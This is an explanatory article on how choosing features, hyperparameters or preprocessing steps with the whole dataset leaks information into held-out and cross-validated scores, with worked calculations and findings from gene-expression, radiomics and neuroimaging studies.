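# Choosing features after looking at all the data: how it inflates held-out scores and how researchers prevent it

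## What a held-out score measures and how a choice can spoil it

A predictive model takes measurements of a case and guesses something unknown, such as whether a tumour will spread, which of two pictures a volunteer is looking at, or whether a borrower will repay. These measurements are the model's features. A feature might be the activity of one gene, or the mean voltage at an electrode between 300 and 500 milliseconds after a picture appears. The correct answer for a case is its label. In training, a program adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers match the known labels of a set of examples as closely as possible.

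A good match on those same examples is weak evidence that the model is good. *Cross-validation*, a chapter in the manual of the widely used machine-learning library scikit-learn, gives the extreme case of a model that repeats the labels it received in training. It gets a perfect score on the old examples and is useless on new ones. Milder versions are common, because a flexible model will fit accidents of its training examples along with the real pattern. Statisticians call this overfitting.

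A held-out score estimates how a model would do on cases nobody has collected yet. The University of Edinburgh's lecture notes *Training, Testing, and Evaluating Different Models* define this quantity as the expected loss on a random future example, where loss is a numerical penalty for a wrong answer. Researchers can't compute it directly, so they estimate it by keeping some labelled examples out of training, running the finished model on them, and counting the errors. If the true accuracy is 80% and there are 100 held-out examples, the score will usually fall within about four points of the truth, and it won't be systematically too high or too low. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls splitting the data this way the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on.

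### Training, validation and test sets

One held-out portion is often not enough, because training determines only part of the model. A person or a search must also choose the hyperparameters, which are settings that training does not learn, such as how many features to keep or how heavily to penalise large weights. The natural way to choose a hyperparameter is to train a model at each candidate value and compare the models on a validation set, which consists of examples that none of them trained on.

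The winning model's validation score is then no longer a fair estimate of its performance, since it won partly by being good and partly by being lucky on those particular examples. So the analyst scores it once more, on a test set that played no part in the comparison. A passage from the textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, which course notes at UMass Amherst reproduce, separates the two jobs: choosing among models, and estimating the error of the one chosen. Its advice is to keep the test set in a "vault" until the end of the analysis. (Some authors swap the names "validation" and "test", so it pays to check which data a paper's final score comes from.)

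### Five-fold cross-validation on 100 examples

Splitting three ways uses up data quickly. With 100 examples, a 60/20/20 division leaves 60 for training and only 20 for the final score, so that one example more or less moves the accuracy by five points. Cross-validation gets more out of the same data by letting every example take a turn in the held-out group. In the five-fold version:

1. Shuffle the 100 examples and deal them into five groups, or folds, of 20.
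2. Set fold 1 aside, train a model on the other 80 examples, and score it on the 20 in fold 1.
3. Throw that model away. Set fold 2 aside, train a new model from scratch on folds 1, 3, 4 and 5, and score it on fold 2.
4. Do the same for folds 3, 4 and 5.
5. Average the five scores.

Each example is now scored exactly once, by a model that did not train on it. In the scikit-learn manual's demonstration, on 150 iris flowers with four measurements each, the five folds gave accuracies between 0.96 and 1, averaging 0.98.

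That average estimates how well this way of building a model performs when trained on 80 examples, rather than how well any one of the five models performs. A final model trained on all 100 will often do slightly better, particularly if performance is still improving quickly with more data. Stanford University's lecture notes *K-fold cross-validation* point out that the average also depends somewhat on how the examples were shuffled.

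An analyst can use cross-validation instead of a validation set to compare hyperparameters. The analyst still needs a final check on other data, because the best of several cross-validated scores is partly due to luck. This check can use a separate test set or nested cross-validation, which puts one cross-validation inside another.

### Accuracy and AUC

Accuracy, the share of correct answers, is misleading when one label is rare. If 5 patients in 100 have a disease, a model that answers "healthy" every time is 95% accurate. Many studies in this field therefore report the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Hanley and McNeil (1982) showed in *The meaning and use of the area under a receiver operating characteristic* that the AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen diseased patient gets a more suspicious rating than a randomly chosen healthy one.

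For example, a model might rate three diseased patients 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two healthy ones 0.6 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair a diseased patient with a healthy one. The model orders five of them correctly and gets one wrong (0.4 against 0.6), so its AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. The model that always answers "healthy" gives everyone the same rating, so it gets 0.5.

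### The condition behind every held-out score

Suppose a fixed model has true accuracy p and is tested on examples drawn at random from the population. It gets each example right with probability p, so the expected share of right answers is also p. The held-out score is therefore an unbiased estimate of the model's true accuracy. A small test set makes the score noisier but does not bias it up or down.

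The argument depends on fixing the model before drawing the test examples, so the model must be chosen without any reference to them. If the analyst chose it partly because of how those examples turned out, then as far as this model is concerned, they are no longer a random draw from the population. They come from the narrower set of samples that would have led the analyst to pick this model, and on samples like that the model tends to do better than p.

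Hardt (2015) writes in *The reusable holdout* that a held-out score is accurate only when "the model is independent of the holdout data". Hardt had prediction competitions in mind, where a team sees its score, changes its model and submits again. But the condition covers everything that shaped the model, including the training algorithm and the analyst's decisions about which columns to drop, when to stop training, or which of two versions to write up. An analyst who bases any of these decisions on the test data breaks the condition, even without passing a test example to the training program.

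Leakage is any route by which information from the scoring data reaches the training of the model or the choices behind it. It can cause inflation, the amount by which the reported score exceeds what the same procedure would achieve on new data. The score is guaranteed to be unbiased if the scoring data are independent of the training and those choices. Otherwise, the bias can be anywhere from negligible to enormous, depending on what information from the scoring data influenced the choice.

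### A split that comes too late

An analyst can easily break the condition while appearing to respect it. Suppose she has thousands of features. Using every example, she ranks them by how strongly each is associated with the label and keeps the top ten. Then she splits the data, trains on one part and tests on the other. The model never trains on a test example, but the test examples helped choose its features.

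scikit-learn's *Common pitfalls*, another chapter of the manual, contains a version of this with 25 features in place of ten. The data are pure noise: 200 examples, 10,000 randomly generated features, and labels from what amounts to a coin flip. No model can do better than 50% on new data of this kind. With the 25 best features picked on all 200 examples before the split, the model's test accuracy came out at 0.76, or 38 right out of 50. Guessing would reach that less than one time in a thousand. When the developers split first and picked the features from the training part alone, the accuracy was 0.5.

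This happens, roughly, because some of the 10,000 random features will correlate by chance with the labels of these 200 people, test examples included, and those features rank highly. Splitting the data protects the score only from choices made after the split. The Stanford notes give the general rule that every part of the method that uses the data, including variable selection, has to go inside the cross-validation.

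### Which choices, and how analysts make them

Three kinds of choice cause this problem: the choice of features, hyperparameters, or a time window. The last comes up whenever the data are recordings. For example, a researcher with a second of brain activity per trial has to decide which stretch to average and give to the model. A time window is strictly a way of building a feature, but it is worth treating separately because people tend to choose windows differently, often from a plot.

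An analyst can make any of these choices by looking or by comparing scores. Looking, or visual inspection, means choosing from plots or summaries without computing how well each option would score. The brain researcher might plot the average response to each picture across all trials and choose the window where the two curves separate. Comparing scores, or tuning, means running the analysis with, say, ten different windows and keeping the one that scores best. Either method breaks the condition if it uses the test examples, though not necessarily to the same degree, because someone who only looks at a plot never finds out which option would have scored best on those examples.

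### How common leakage is

The best-known count of papers affected by leakage comes from *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023). The two Princeton computer scientists gathered reviews in which specialists looked for errors in their own field's use of machine learning, rather than rechecking individual papers themselves. They found 22 such reviews in 17 fields, all reporting leakage, with 294 affected papers in total.

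Kapoor and Narayanan call the total a lower bound because fields use different words for the same mistake, which makes reviews hard to find, and because most reviewers read only the papers and not the code. They also reanalysed prominent studies on predicting civil wars, in which complex models had seemed to beat decades-old logistic regression by a wide margin. The advantage disappeared after they fixed the leakage, and none of the errors had been visible from the text of the papers.

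The count has since grown to 648 papers, 30 fields and 41 reviews, according to a running list on the project's website, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, last updated in May 2024. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) cites both totals and says leakage "invalidated" the results of the 294 papers. That word is too strong because, as the Princeton researchers note, a failure of this kind means the evidence is insufficient, and the claim may still be true.

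Only part of this concerns choices made after seeing the data, because Kapoor and Narayanan's "leakage" is broader than the definition above. It also covers illegitimate features, such as using a patient's blood-pressure drugs to predict high blood pressure, and test sets drawn from the wrong population. Selecting features on the training and test data together is one of their eight types of leakage, and it appears in nine of the 41 reviews on the running list. Three of those reviews, which account for 72 papers, list no other fault. The other six list it with other faults, and adding all their papers brings the total to 159. So feature selection affects between 11% and 25% of the 648 papers.

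Those percentages depend as much on which fields reviewers examined as on how researchers behave. For instance, 156 of the 648 papers come from a single review of legal prediction, and all of them are listed for other kinds of leakage. Rates within a field are more informative, and they are higher. For two reviews, the Princeton list records feature selection as the only fault in the flagged papers. Christodoulou and colleagues found problems in 48 of 71 clinical epidemiology papers, and Barnett and colleagues found them in 23 of 41 genomics papers.

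There is no comparable figure for the other choices. The taxonomy has no separate type for tuning hyperparameters on the test data or for picking time windows from a plot of all the data, although both fall under its general heading of failing to separate training from test data. I can't reliably guess how common these choices are, because reviewers can't count them in papers that report only the winning setting.

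A count of papers also doesn't measure how wrong their scores are. Roth measured that by running matched leaky and clean analyses on 2,047 public datasets with a median of about 1,900 examples. Using all the data to compute the averages for rescaling the features is technically leakage, but it changed the AUC by no more than 0.005. Picking among several models by their test scores raised the AUC by 0.040 on average, and raised it in 92% of the datasets.

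## Choosing features with the labels of the whole dataset

The scikit-learn demonstration of selecting features before splitting the data used 200 examples. The same mistake inflates held-out scores more when there are fewer examples. Simple arithmetic for a dataset of 60 examples and 10,000 noise features shows why.

### The best of 10,000 noise features

Suppose 60 people, 30 with a positive label and 30 with a negative one, each have 10,000 features produced by a random number generator. None of these features can predict a new person's label. In this sample, though, every feature will correlate slightly with the labels by chance, just as 60 coin flips seldom give exactly 30 heads.

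The correlation coefficient measures the linear relationship between two quantities on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means there is none. For a noise feature, the correlation with the labels averages 0 and has a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1), where n is the number of examples. With 60 examples, the standard deviation is 1/√59, or about 0.13, so roughly two thirds of the noise features will have correlations between −0.13 and 0.13, and about one in twenty will fall outside ±0.25.

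An analyst who ranks all 10,000 features and keeps the top few selects the most extreme correlations. With 60 examples, a noise feature has a correlation of 0.48 or more, positive or negative, about once in 10,000 tries. The strongest of the 10,000 will therefore usually have a correlation of about 0.5, and roughly 15 will reach 0.4. A correlation of 0.5 across 60 people would be strong evidence of a real relationship if the researcher had named the feature beforehand, but noise alone nearly always produces one that strong among 10,000 features.

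Each feature can be pictured as a column of 60 coin flips, where heads is a guess of "positive" and tails a guess of "negative". A column matches 30 of the 60 labels on average. The chance that it matches at least 45, or at most 15, is about 1.3 in 10,000, so 10,000 columns will usually include one or two like this. A column that is wrong 45 times is as useful as one that is right 45 times, because the analyst can reverse it. Matching 45 of the 60 labels corresponds to a correlation of 0.5.

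### Why the later split does not catch it

The winning column agrees with 45 of the 60 labels. Suppose the analyst now follows the standard cross-validation procedure with that column. She splits the 60 people into ten folds of six, holds out one fold, trains the model on the other 54 people and scores it on the six.

The ranking treated all 60 people alike, so the 45 agreements are spread randomly among them. On average, the column agrees with 75% of the 54 training labels and 75% of the six held-out labels, or 4.5 people instead of the 3 expected from guessing. The model learns the rule "heads means positive" from the training people, and the rule appears to hold for the held-out people too. The score over the ten folds is therefore near 75%.

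The confirmation is worthless because the analyst used the labels of the six held-out people to choose the column, so she only tests columns that already agree with those labels. If the column had matched only 1.5 of the six labels instead of 4.5, its total would have been 42 out of 60, about ten other columns would have ranked above it, and she would be testing one of those.

If she instead sets the six people aside before ranking, some column will still match about 41 of the remaining 54 labels, which looks as impressive as before. But that column is unrelated to the labels of the six people she set aside, so it gets three of them right on average. In the next fold, a different column will rank first and also do no better than chance, on average, on the people held out. The average over the ten folds will be close to 50%.

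Cross-validation scores a way of building models, which here includes ranking the features, so each fold can end up with different features. Kuncheva and Rodríguez (2018), in *On feature selection protocols for very low-sample-size data*, point out that the analyst usually hands over the same list of features under either procedure, since the final list comes from all the data in both cases. Only the accuracy reported with the list differs.

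Models normally use several features, so the chance correlations add up. In the 60-person dataset, the ten strongest noise features have an average correlation of about 0.44 with the labels, so the positive and negative groups are about one standard deviation apart on each feature. Because the features are unrelated to one another, their errors partly cancel when a model adds them, and the sum separates the groups by about √10, or 3.2, standard deviations. A cutoff halfway between the groups classifies about 94% of people correctly. A real model would do a little worse because it has to estimate each feature's weight from the training folds.

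*Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026), a tutorial for biomedical researchers, uses a dataset of this size. In the flawed version, the analyst ranks 10,000 noise features using all 60 labels, keeps the top-ranked ones, and then runs ten-fold cross-validation on a linear support vector machine, a classifier that separates the groups with a flat boundary. The accuracy is 93.3%, or 56 of 60 correct. When the analyst ranks the features inside the training folds instead, accuracy is 51.7%, or 31 of 60.

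The tutorial sets the counts in this teaching example in advance instead of simulating them. The correct version also moves the choice of hyperparameters inside the folds, so the gap isn't due to feature selection alone. Still, the rough calculation above gives about the same figure for ten features, so 93.3% is a believable result for pure noise.

### How the fault came to light in cancer research

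Datasets with far more features than samples became common around 2000 with microarrays, devices that measure the activity of thousands of genes in a tissue sample at once. A typical study had 10 to 100 samples. Several research groups reported that two or three genes were enough to classify tumours almost perfectly.

Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, showed that some research groups had reported low error rates partly because of how they chose genes. One group picked three genes using all the tissue samples, then split the samples into training and test sets 200 times. Its average test error was 10.7% on colon tissues and zero on leukemia samples. When Ambroise and McLachlan instead selected genes using only the training samples in each round of validation, they estimated errors of about 15% and 5%, respectively.

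Their main experiment used the same two datasets. The colon data had 62 tissues (40 tumours and 22 normal) and 2,000 genes, and the leukemia data had 72 samples of two types of the disease and 7,129 genes. For the colon data they proceeded as follows:

1. Split the tissues at random into 31 for training and 31 for testing, with the same mix of tumour and normal tissue in each half.
2. On the training half, train a support vector machine on all the genes, drop the genes with the smallest weights, retrain, and continue down to a handful of genes.
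3. Estimate the error the faulty way, by cross-validating only the classifier on genes that the whole training half had already selected.
4. Estimate it again with ten-fold cross-validation in which every fold repeats the gene selection from scratch.
5. Compare both estimates with the error on the 31 test tissues, which had played no part in anything.
6. Repeat for 50 random splits and average.

The test error was lowest, at 17.5%, when the classifier kept 26 genes. Cross-validation that repeated the gene selection in each fold came close to the test error on both datasets, while the faulty estimate was far too optimistic on the colon data. When Ambroise and McLachlan applied the procedures to all 62 colon tissues, they put the bias at 10 to 15 percentage points. For the leukemia data it was 2 to 3 points, and they attributed the difference to the two leukemias being easier to tell apart.

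They found the same with a different classifier and a different search, which starts with no genes and adds one at a time. For the colon data, the faulty error estimate was lowest with only three genes, at 6.5%. The corrected error was about 15%. For leukemia, three genes gave a faulty estimate of zero and a corrected one of about 5%. The classifiers did work, but considerably less well than the papers had reported.

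One reason to trust the corrected estimate is that it agreed with the test halves. Kuncheva and Rodríguez checked this on much smaller samples, using a public dataset of 452 heart recordings with 279 features each. They drew 20 recordings at a time, selected features and trained a classifier on those, and used the other 432 to measure the classifier's true accuracy. Over 100 draws, the faulty procedure's estimates were far above the true accuracy. The correct procedure's estimates were slightly below it, probably because each fold trains on 19 recordings and the final classifier on 20. Underestimating accuracy is much less harmful, and the error shrinks as the dataset grows.

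Researchers were slow to adopt the correct procedure. Four years after Ambroise and McLachlan's paper, *A comparison of univariate and multivariate gene selection techniques* cited nine publications whose results still had this bias. In January 2018, Kuncheva and Rodríguez looked at 17 recent papers on feature selection, picked without regard to their methods. Six used the faulty procedure, seven used the correct one, and four didn't give enough detail to tell. Seventeen papers are too few to estimate a rate reliably, but the error was evidently still common among feature selection researchers.

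### Few examples and many features

The inflation varies greatly from one dataset to another. Much of this variation follows from the first calculation in this section. The number of examples and the number of features affect how strongly the best noise feature correlates with the labels by chance, and a stronger correlation can inflate the score more. The table gives the typical strongest correlation between the labels and a set of pure noise features.

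| Examples | 100 noise features | 10,000 noise features |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| 200 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.13 |

The number of examples matters more than the number of features. Going from 100 to 10,000 features raises the strongest chance correlation by less than half, while going from 60 to 1,000 examples cuts it by about three quarters. Choosing from 100 features with 60 examples is therefore much more dangerous than choosing from 10,000 features with 6,000 examples, although the ratio of features to examples is the same. Researchers often summarise the danger with that ratio, which is reasonable only as a first guide.

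Real data near the top right corner of the table behave much like the noise. Datta and Miranda Soberanis (2026), in *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning*, used public data from the blood samples of 59 people, 40 with Parkinson's disease and 19 without, with 22,277 measurements of gene activity per person. They ranked the measurements by how strongly they differed between patients and controls, kept the best 50, and trained an elastic net, a form of logistic regression that shrinks small weights to zero. The AUC was 0.998 when they ranked the measurements on all 59 people and 0.711 when they ranked them inside each training fold, using the same folds and model.

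With so few people, the size of that gap is uncertain (its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.10 to 0.48), but its direction is clear. The experiment also shows that it is legitimate to choose features using labels, as long as they are only the training labels. The same model scored at chance with measurements chosen without the labels, and between 0.71 and 0.80 when the ranking used only the training labels.

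The most systematic comparison across real datasets comes from radiomics, a field that extracts hundreds or thousands of numerical features from medical scans. Demircioğlu (2021), in *Measuring the bias of incorrect application of feature selection*, collected ten public datasets, which between them covered lung, prostate, thyroid, brain, and head and neck cancers. On each one, Demircioğlu combined seven methods of feature selection with six types of classifier, keeping between 1 and 32 features, and ran everything twice under ten-fold cross-validation, once with the selection before the split and once inside the folds. The comparison is between the best AUC under each scheme. These are six of the ten datasets:

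| Cancer and scan | Patients | Features | AUC, selection inside folds | AUC, selection before split | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung, CT | 183 | 1,004 | 0.621 | 0.770 | 0.149 |
| Prostate, MRI | 100 | 7,105 | 0.854 | 1.000 | 0.146 |
| Brain (glioma), MRI | 51 | 396 | 0.865 | 0.972 | 0.107 |
| Thyroid, ultrasound | 768 | 940 | 0.631 | 0.698 | 0.067 |
| Lung, PET | 262 | 117 | 0.646 | 0.687 | 0.041 |
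| Prostate, MRI (second dataset) | 260 | 264 | 0.965 | 0.985 | 0.020 |

The inflation averaged about 0.09 over all ten datasets. The first row is the worst kind of case in practice, because the correctly measured score of 0.62 is not much better than guessing, while 0.77 looks good enough that a hospital might want to test the model. The second row has an AUC of exactly 1, which should make readers suspicious in a paper on 100 patients.

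Demircioğlu also found that inflation tended to be larger in datasets with fewer patients per feature (correlation −0.72). With only ten datasets this is a rough pattern, and the second prostate dataset shows that other things matter too. Both columns report the best of many models on the same folds, so even the AUCs from the correct procedure are probably somewhat too high.

At the other extreme, the fault barely mattered in *Smoking-Stratified Signal Decomposition and Feature Selection for Never-Smoker Cancer Classification* (Popuri, Haince and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had blood measurements of 129 metabolites (small molecules produced by the body's chemistry) from 1,038 people, 771 of whom had lung or breast cancer. They wanted a short list of metabolites that would detect cancer in people who had never smoked. They separated those linked to cancer from those linked to smoking,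 then combined four selection methods into one ranking and kept 19 metabolites. They did all of this on the complete dataset, knowing that it could bias the result.

So they repeated the whole selection inside each of five training folds. The AUC among people who had never smoked was 0.910 with the faulty procedure and 0.901 with the correct one. The difference of 0.009 is smaller than the standard error of the corrected score, 0.019. They fixed the number of metabolites at 19 in both versions, so the correction doesn't cover the choice of that number, and the true inflation could be slightly larger.

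This result is expected. If all 129 features were noise, the strongest correlation in 1,038 people would be about 0.09. The metabolite with the clearest link to cancer explained 7.8% of the variation, which is a correlation of about 0.28. Noise was therefore unlikely to displace metabolites with a real link to cancer, and 11 of the 19 were selected in all five folds. Selection also had little room to inflate the score, because a model with all 129 metabolites and no selection already had an AUC of 0.895.

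Most tabular datasets outside medicine are closer to this case than to the Parkinson's data. Roth found that feature selection inflated scores negligibly in datasets of ordinary dimension, and by 0.018 on average in 49 datasets with many features relative to examples.

The relevant sample size here is the number of independent people. Baygin and colleagues note that searching 10,000 features in 30 patients stays risky even if each patient supplies hundreds of images. Two images of one patient share that patient's quirks, so the second adds little new evidence that a feature tracks the disease.

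### How strong the real signal is

Choosing features with the labels of the whole dataset can inflate scores by very different amounts in two datasets of the same size. Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2024) give the clearest evidence in *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*. They used brain scans from four large studies to measure how strongly the activity in different brain regions rises and falls together, and tried to predict each person's age, performance on a reasoning test, and rating of attention problems from these connections. Their model was a ridge regression, which fits a weighted sum and penalises large weights, on the 5% of connections that the selection step ranked highest. They ran five-fold cross-validation 100 times with different random splits.

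They scored the predictions by their correlation with the true values. In one of the studies, with between 424 and 605 participants depending on the target, the results were these:

| Target | Correlation, selection inside folds | Inflation from selecting on all the data |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| Reasoning test | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| Attention problems | 0.01 | 0.47 |

The brain connections carried essentially no information about attention problems, yet the faulty procedure produced a correlation of 0.48, which many researchers would gladly publish. The same fault changed the result for age very little on the same kind of data.

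This happens because real and spurious features compete for selection. Age affects many connections strongly, so those connections fill most of the top 5% whether or not the ranking includes the test participants. If no connection is related to the target, every connection in the top 5% is there by chance, partly because of chance patterns in the test participants' data. The score is therefore most inflated when effects are weak or doubtful, which is when researchers most need it to tell signal from noise.

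The pattern held in the other three studies. The inflation ranged from 0.03 to 0.52 across all combinations of study and target, and was smallest in the study with the most participants, nearly 8,000. Rosenblatt and colleagues also found that the model weights from the faulty procedure correlated with those from the correct one at 0.39 to 0.72, lower than for any other kind of leakage they tried. A researcher who reads the weights to learn which connections matter may therefore draw the wrong conclusions, even for a target like age, where the score hardly changes.

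Strong signal also limits the inflation because no score can exceed its maximum. The second prostate dataset in the radiomics table had a correct AUC of 0.965, so no error could have added more than 0.035. Ambroise and McLachlan saw a similar effect in the colon data. When they removed six tissues whose labels other researchers had doubted, the estimated bias dropped almost to zero. They did not find this reassuring. They argue that almost any set of genes will do well once the hard-to-classify tissues are gone, which leaves no room for selection to inflate the score.

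*Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (Sharma, 2026) is a more controlled test of how real features compete with noise. Sharma took eight datasets, six real and two artificial, with between 150 and 6,366 examples, and added at least 150 columns of pure noise to each. Sharma then kept the 25 features most strongly related to the label, ranking them once on the training data alone and once on the whole dataset, with identical splits and models. Ranking on the whole dataset raised the AUC by 0.0193 on average (95% confidence interval 0.0063 to 0.0339), and raised it in seven of the eight datasets.

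The gains varied widely across datasets. The iris dataset gained 4.94 points. It has 150 flowers and only four real features, so at least 21 of the 25 selected features had to be noise columns. A breast cancer dataset with 569 patients gained almost nothing. It has 30 real features, more than the 25 to be selected, and they predict the diagnosis very well, so noise columns were presumably seldom chosen. Sharma's average is much smaller than the figures from radiomics and the Parkinson's data, mostly because several of its datasets are easy problems with hundreds of examples.

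### How hard the search is and which model uses the result

Ranking features one at a time is a mild form of search. A program that tries many combinations of features has more chances to find one that fits chance patterns in a particular sample. Lecocke and Hess (2007), in *An Empirical Study of Univariate and Genetic Algorithm-Based Feature Selection*, measured this on six published gene-expression datasets with three types of classifier. They compared ranking single genes with a genetic algorithm, which starts from random sets of genes, keeps those that separate the groups best, recombines and slightly alters them, and repeats this for many generations.

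They defined the selection bias as the error from cross-validation with selection inside the folds, minus the error with selection outside. It averaged 3 percentage points for the simple ranking and 8 for the genetic algorithm. The genetic algorithm's extra searching didn't improve accuracy. With selection inside the folds, its average error was 14.6%, compared with 14.2% for the simple ranking. Selecting features outside the folds would have shifted the comparison by about five points in the genetic algorithm's favor.

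The same concern applies to searches that train a model on every candidate set and keep the set with the best cross-validated accuracy. Kuncheva and Rodríguez repeated an earlier experiment of this kind on 208 sonar recordings with 60 features. The search added one feature at a time, always the one that most improved the accuracy. They compared the accuracy measured during the search with the accuracy on recordings the search had never used. There was already a gap when the search used half of the recordings, and it grew sharply when the search used only 42 and then 21. The problem is hardly high-dimensional, but the gap still appears because the search tries so many combinations of the 60 features.

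However, the bias from a search also depends on the size of the dataset. Popuri and colleagues selected features with four methods and a combined ranking, but this did little harm because, with 1,038 people, features matched the labels very little by chance. A more complicated method also doesn't always produce more bias. In the radiomics comparison, the lasso (a regression that sets most weights to zero) had some of the largest inflation. The smallest tended to come from the procedure that Ambroise and McLachlan had tested, in which a support vector machine discards its weakest features step by step. Even that method inflated the AUC by 0.07 on the first prostate dataset when Demircioğlu paired it with one of the classifiers.

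The inflation also depends on the model that receives the features. In Sharma's experiment, the fault added about 2.5 points to the AUC of logistic regression and of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new case the majority label among the most similar known cases. It added only 0.74 points for a random forest, which averages many decision trees. Sharma suggests that a forest can largely ignore irrelevant features, so it gains less from spurious ones that look useful. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it.

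A random forest is not a reliable safeguard. Datta and Miranda Soberanis also ran one on the Parkinson's data, with the same 50 measurements per fold. Its AUC was 0.747 when they ranked the measurements inside the folds and 0.963 when they ranked them on all 59 people. The inflation of 0.22 was smaller than the 0.29 for the elastic net, but still enough to make a moderately useful blood test look nearly perfect.

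## Choosing features by statistics that ignore the labels

To choose blood measurements without using the diagnoses, Datta and Miranda Soberanis kept the 1,000 that varied most from person to person. The elastic net scored near chance whether they did this before splitting the data (an AUC of 0.502) or inside the training folds (0.476), and they concluded that this kind of selection caused no inflation.

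Variance filtering, as this is called, is one of several common steps that use the features and ignore the labels:

- **Variance filtering** keeps the features whose values vary most across examples.
- **Rescaling** subtracts each feature's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so that all features are on a common scale.
- **Imputation** fills in missing values, for instance with the feature's median or with values from similar examples.
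- **Merging rare categories** puts, say, every occupation that occurs fewer than five times under "other".

Each step computes something from the examples, such as a mean or a list of features to keep. If the analyst does this before the split, the held-out examples contribute to the result. A unit conversion fixed in advance computes nothing from the data, so it is safe at any point, as Baygin and colleagues note.

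Researchers often take these steps on the whole dataset. *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing* (Moscovich and Rosset, 2019) reviews the 20 papers published in *Science* between January 2017 and mid-2018 that tested a predictive model on held-out data. Seven of them appeared to have taken such steps on all their data.

### The textbook argument that these steps are safe

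*The Elements of Statistical Learning* tells readers to repeat every modelling step inside cross-validation, but it makes an exception for steps that ignore the labels. Its example is keeping the 1,000 features with the highest variance across all 50 samples. Because the filter doesn't use the labels, the textbook argues, "it does not give the predictors an unfair advantage". The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

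1. Choosing features before the split inflates the score because the choice favours features that happen to match the held-out labels.
2. A step that ignores the labels cannot favour those features.
3. Therefore the held-out score is as fair as if the analyst had taken the step after the split.

Choosing features without using the labels prevents inflated held-out scores when the features carry no information about the labels. If the labels are coin flips, they are unrelated to anything an analyst can compute from the features, however many examples the computation uses. A model built this way will therefore be right half the time on average, on both held-out and new examples. In contrast, ranking noise features by their association with the labels across all the data can produce a held-out score above 90%.

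The first premise is weak because it treats one way that held-out examples can affect the score as the only way. The conclusion also requires held-out examples to resemble new examples in their features, both before and after the step. The step can break that resemblance because the analyst computed it partly from the held-out examples and not from the new ones.

Moscovich and Rosset use a deliberately absurd preprocessing step to show that validation scores can be inflated even when the step uses no labels. It leaves every training and validation example unchanged and replaces the features of any other example with zero. Suppose there is one feature, and the outcome always equals it. A regression on the training examples learns this rule and makes no errors on the validation examples. For a new example the feature becomes zero, so the model always predicts zero, and its squared error averages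 1 if the feature has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

No analyst would do this, but ordinary steps can have the same fault to a lesser degree. When an analyst computes a step from the training and validation features together, Moscovich and Rosset define the resulting bias as the average validation error minus the average error on new examples. A positive bias makes the model look worse than it is, and a negative bias makes it look better.

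### Variance filtering before linear regression

Their main example is close to the textbook's. They generated data with 100 features and multiplied five of them by 5, so those five varied much more than the rest. The outcome was a randomly weighted sum of all 100 features plus noise. They kept the ten features with the highest variance across the training and validation examples together, then fitted a linear regression to 20 to 60 training examples. Because they had generated the data, they could also measure the error on as many new examples as they liked. They averaged the results over 100,000 repetitions, and also ran a version with 1,000 features and 200 to 600 training examples.

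The faulty procedure made the validation error higher than the error on new examples, so the model looked worse than it was. Selecting features with the labels has the opposite effect.

To find the reason, Moscovich and Rosset analyzed the simplest case, in which the filter keeps a single feature and there is no noise. Suppose there are 50 independent features, all with a true variance of 1, and ten training and ten validation examples. The filter keeps the feature with the largest sum of squares over the 20 examples, which is nearly the same as choosing the largest sample variance. Since the true variances are equal, which feature it keeps is pure luck. That feature's squared values average about 1.9 in these examples, but they will average 1 in new ones.

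The regression then estimates the feature's weight from ten examples. The estimate is inaccurate because the 49 discarded features also affect the outcome and act as noise. The model's prediction multiplies the mistake in the weight by the feature's value, so the mistake adds more error on examples with extreme values. The validation examples have such values, which is partly why the filter kept the feature. By Moscovich and Rosset's formula, the mistake in the weight adds about 6 to the average squared error on validation examples and about 3 on new ones.

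A smaller effect works in the other direction. Because the filter kept the feature with the largest values, the 49 discarded features have slightly small values in the validation examples, so ignoring them adds slightly less error there (about 48.1, against 49 on new examples). The total error is about 54 on the validation examples and 52 on new ones, both worse than the 50 that always guessing zero would give.

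The balance between the two effects depends mainly on the number of features per training example. With 50 features and 60 training examples, the weight is fairly accurate, so the smaller effect dominates and the validation error is too low, but only by about 0.2%. If the number of features grows while the number of examples stays fixed, the bias grows without limit, roughly in proportion to features per training example. If the number of examples grows instead, the bias disappears.

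### A case where the score is too good

Merging rare categories can considerably inflate a model's held-out score. Suppose there are 20 equally common occupations, each with its own average outcome, and the data consist of 20 training examples and one held-out example, with no noise. The analyst merges any occupation that occurs only once in the full dataset into "other". The model predicts the training average for each remaining occupation and zero for "other".

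The held-out person counts towards the total for their own occupation. If one training example shares that occupation, the total is two, so the occupation remains a separate category and the model predicts the outcome exactly. If a new person's occupation occurs only once in the dataset, the analyst has already merged it into "other", so the model can't use it to predict their outcome. By Moscovich and Rosset's formula, the expected squared error is 0.36 for the held-out person and 0.72 for the new one, so the validation error is half the true error.

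Even this one step can bias the validation error in either direction. In their simulations with a different cutoff for rarity, the sign of the bias changed with the amount of noise and the size of the validation set. Their third example was rescaling features before fitting the lasso. With five features, the validation error was slightly too high. An extreme value in the held-out example raises the feature's estimated standard deviation, which makes the lasso shrink that feature's weight too much, and the resulting error is largest on examples with extreme values. When they also used the faulty scores to choose how strongly the lasso shrinks its weights, the chosen models did slightly worse on new data.

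### Why the measured effects are so small

These biases are hard to detect in ordinary datasets. Sharma found that rescaling features using all the data changed the AUC by −0.01 percentage points on average, and that filling missing values with medians from all the data changed it by −0.11 points. Neither change differed reliably from zero. In Roth's much larger collection, rescaling using all the data raised the AUC by 0.005 with 50 examples and had no measurable effect with 500.

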